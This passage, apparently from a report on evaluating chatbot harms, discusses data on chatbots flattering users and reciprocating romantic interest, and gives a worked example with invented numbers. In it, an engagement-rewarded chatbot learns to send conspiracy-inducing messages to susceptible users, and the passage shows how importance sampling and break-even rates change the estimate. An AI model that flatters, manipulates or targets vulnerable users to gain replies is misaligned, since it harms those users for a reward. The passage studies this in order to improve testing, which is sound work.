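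That is still less than the 9 to 12 points by which the leading models of early 2025 moved the average person in one conversation. The total is therefore possible if each session works as well as the last, but it may not. Hackenburg and colleagues measured single conversations on political issues, and the fortieth compliment probably has less effect than the first. Friends and coworkers may also object during the ten weeks.

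The transcript's content matches the logs well. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or affirmation, and 37.5% told users that they or their ideas had great significance. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, which is the kind of mutual reinforcement a spiral requires. However, Moore and colleagues say that these behaviors are not unique to delusional conversations. Chatbots flatter many people who never develop delusions. The match makes the transcript credible as an account of one person, but it doesn't show how many people would respond this way.

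The tester should therefore keep the spiral, use it to probe the policy, and give it a low weight in any estimate of harm.

### The same result at 30% and 0.1%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company trains a chatbot on 1,000 simulated users and gives it a reward of 1 for each reply they send. In testing, 30% of the users "convert", meaning that a message about hidden enemies raises their belief in a conspiracy theory by more than 40 points. Each converted user sends 10 extra replies, while each of the other 700 finds the message off-putting and sends one fewer.

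If the policy sends the message to everyone, it gains

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 replies per user

so it learns to do that. Now suppose the simulated users are realistic in every way except their numbers, and only 0.1% of real users would convert. The tester can correct for this with importance sampling, the method that Corso and colleagues describe for estimating the probability of rare failures. Each simulated user gets a weight equal to the real share of such users divided by their share in the test:

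- Users who convert get a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.0033.
- All other users get a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

With these weights, sending the message to everyone yields

0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × 1 = −0.989

Sending the message now reduces replies by almost one per user. A policy that treats everyone alike no longer gains replies by sending it, so the incentive in the test report has disappeared.

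The result changes if the policy can recognize the users who would convert. A policy that never made a mistake would gain 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 replies per user, and its gain would stay positive however rare such users were. Suppose instead that it finds 80% of them:

- If it also sends the message to 5% of the others, it gains 0.008 and loses 0.050, so targeting doesn't pay.
- If it sends the message to only 0.5% of the others, it gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so targeting pays.

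The break-even point is a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, or one mistake per 125 ordinary users.

With these rewards, sending the message raises the expected reward whenever a user has more than a 1 in 11 chance of converting. In the original test, every user's chance is above that before they say anything. If only 0.1% of users would convert, the policy first needs a clue that is about 100 times as common among those users as among others. In Williams and colleagues' test with identical openings, harmful behavior was less than 4 times as common with gameable users as with others, though half of the users in that test were gameable.

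When the incentive survives, it barely changes the average reward. Per million users, the policy that finds 80% of susceptible users with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% converts 800 people and gains about 3,000 replies, an increase a company would hardly notice. The gain may also be too small for the policy to learn to act on the incentive during training.

The tester has to apply the weights to the reward during training as well as to the final figures, because a policy trained on unweighted users learns to send the message to everyone. Changing "30% converted" to "0.1% converted" in the report would describe the harm this policy would do, but training on a realistic population would never have produced the policy.

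### When nobody knows the true rate

The tester doesn't know whether the right share is 1%, 0.1% or far less. Choosing one number would hide this uncertainty, so the report can give results for several. The table uses the same rewards and a policy that finds 80% of the users who would convert.

| Share of users who would convert | Change in replies per user if everyone gets the message | Highest false-alarm rate at which targeting pays | Conversions per million users with targeting |
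|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +2.3 | Any | 240,000 |
| 1% | −0.89 | 8% | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | −0.99 | 0.8% | 800 |
| 0.01% | −1.00 | 0.08% | 80 |
| 0.001% | −1.00 | 0.008% | 8 |

A critic could fairly object that a range from 8 to 8,000 conversions doesn't help anyone decide whether to release the chatbot. A break-even share is more useful, because the tester can calculate it without guessing how many susceptible people exist. If the policy finds 80% of them and wrongly targets 0.5% of other users, it gains from this message whenever more than about one user in 1,600 is susceptible. Other researchers can check that claim against data, which they can't do with the claim that 30% of simulated users converted.

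The break-even share also depends on the rewards. If a converted user sent 100 extra replies instead of 10, the break-even share would fall to about one in 16,000. The range should therefore cover the reward as well as the share, especially since nobody has measured how much a delusional spiral increases a person's chatbot use.

Current evidence often can't show whether the true share is above or below the line. A panel the size of Chen and colleagues' could at best have ruled out shares above about one in 400. To rule out a share of one in 1,600 with 95% confidence, researchers would need to find no conversions among about 4,800 randomly chosen people who had the same exposure. Studies of changes within one conversation can be that large, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested 76,977 people. Researchers could use the individual shifts in such data to measure how often a short conversation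 moves someone by more than 40 points. No comparable data exist for a spiral that lasts ten weeks.
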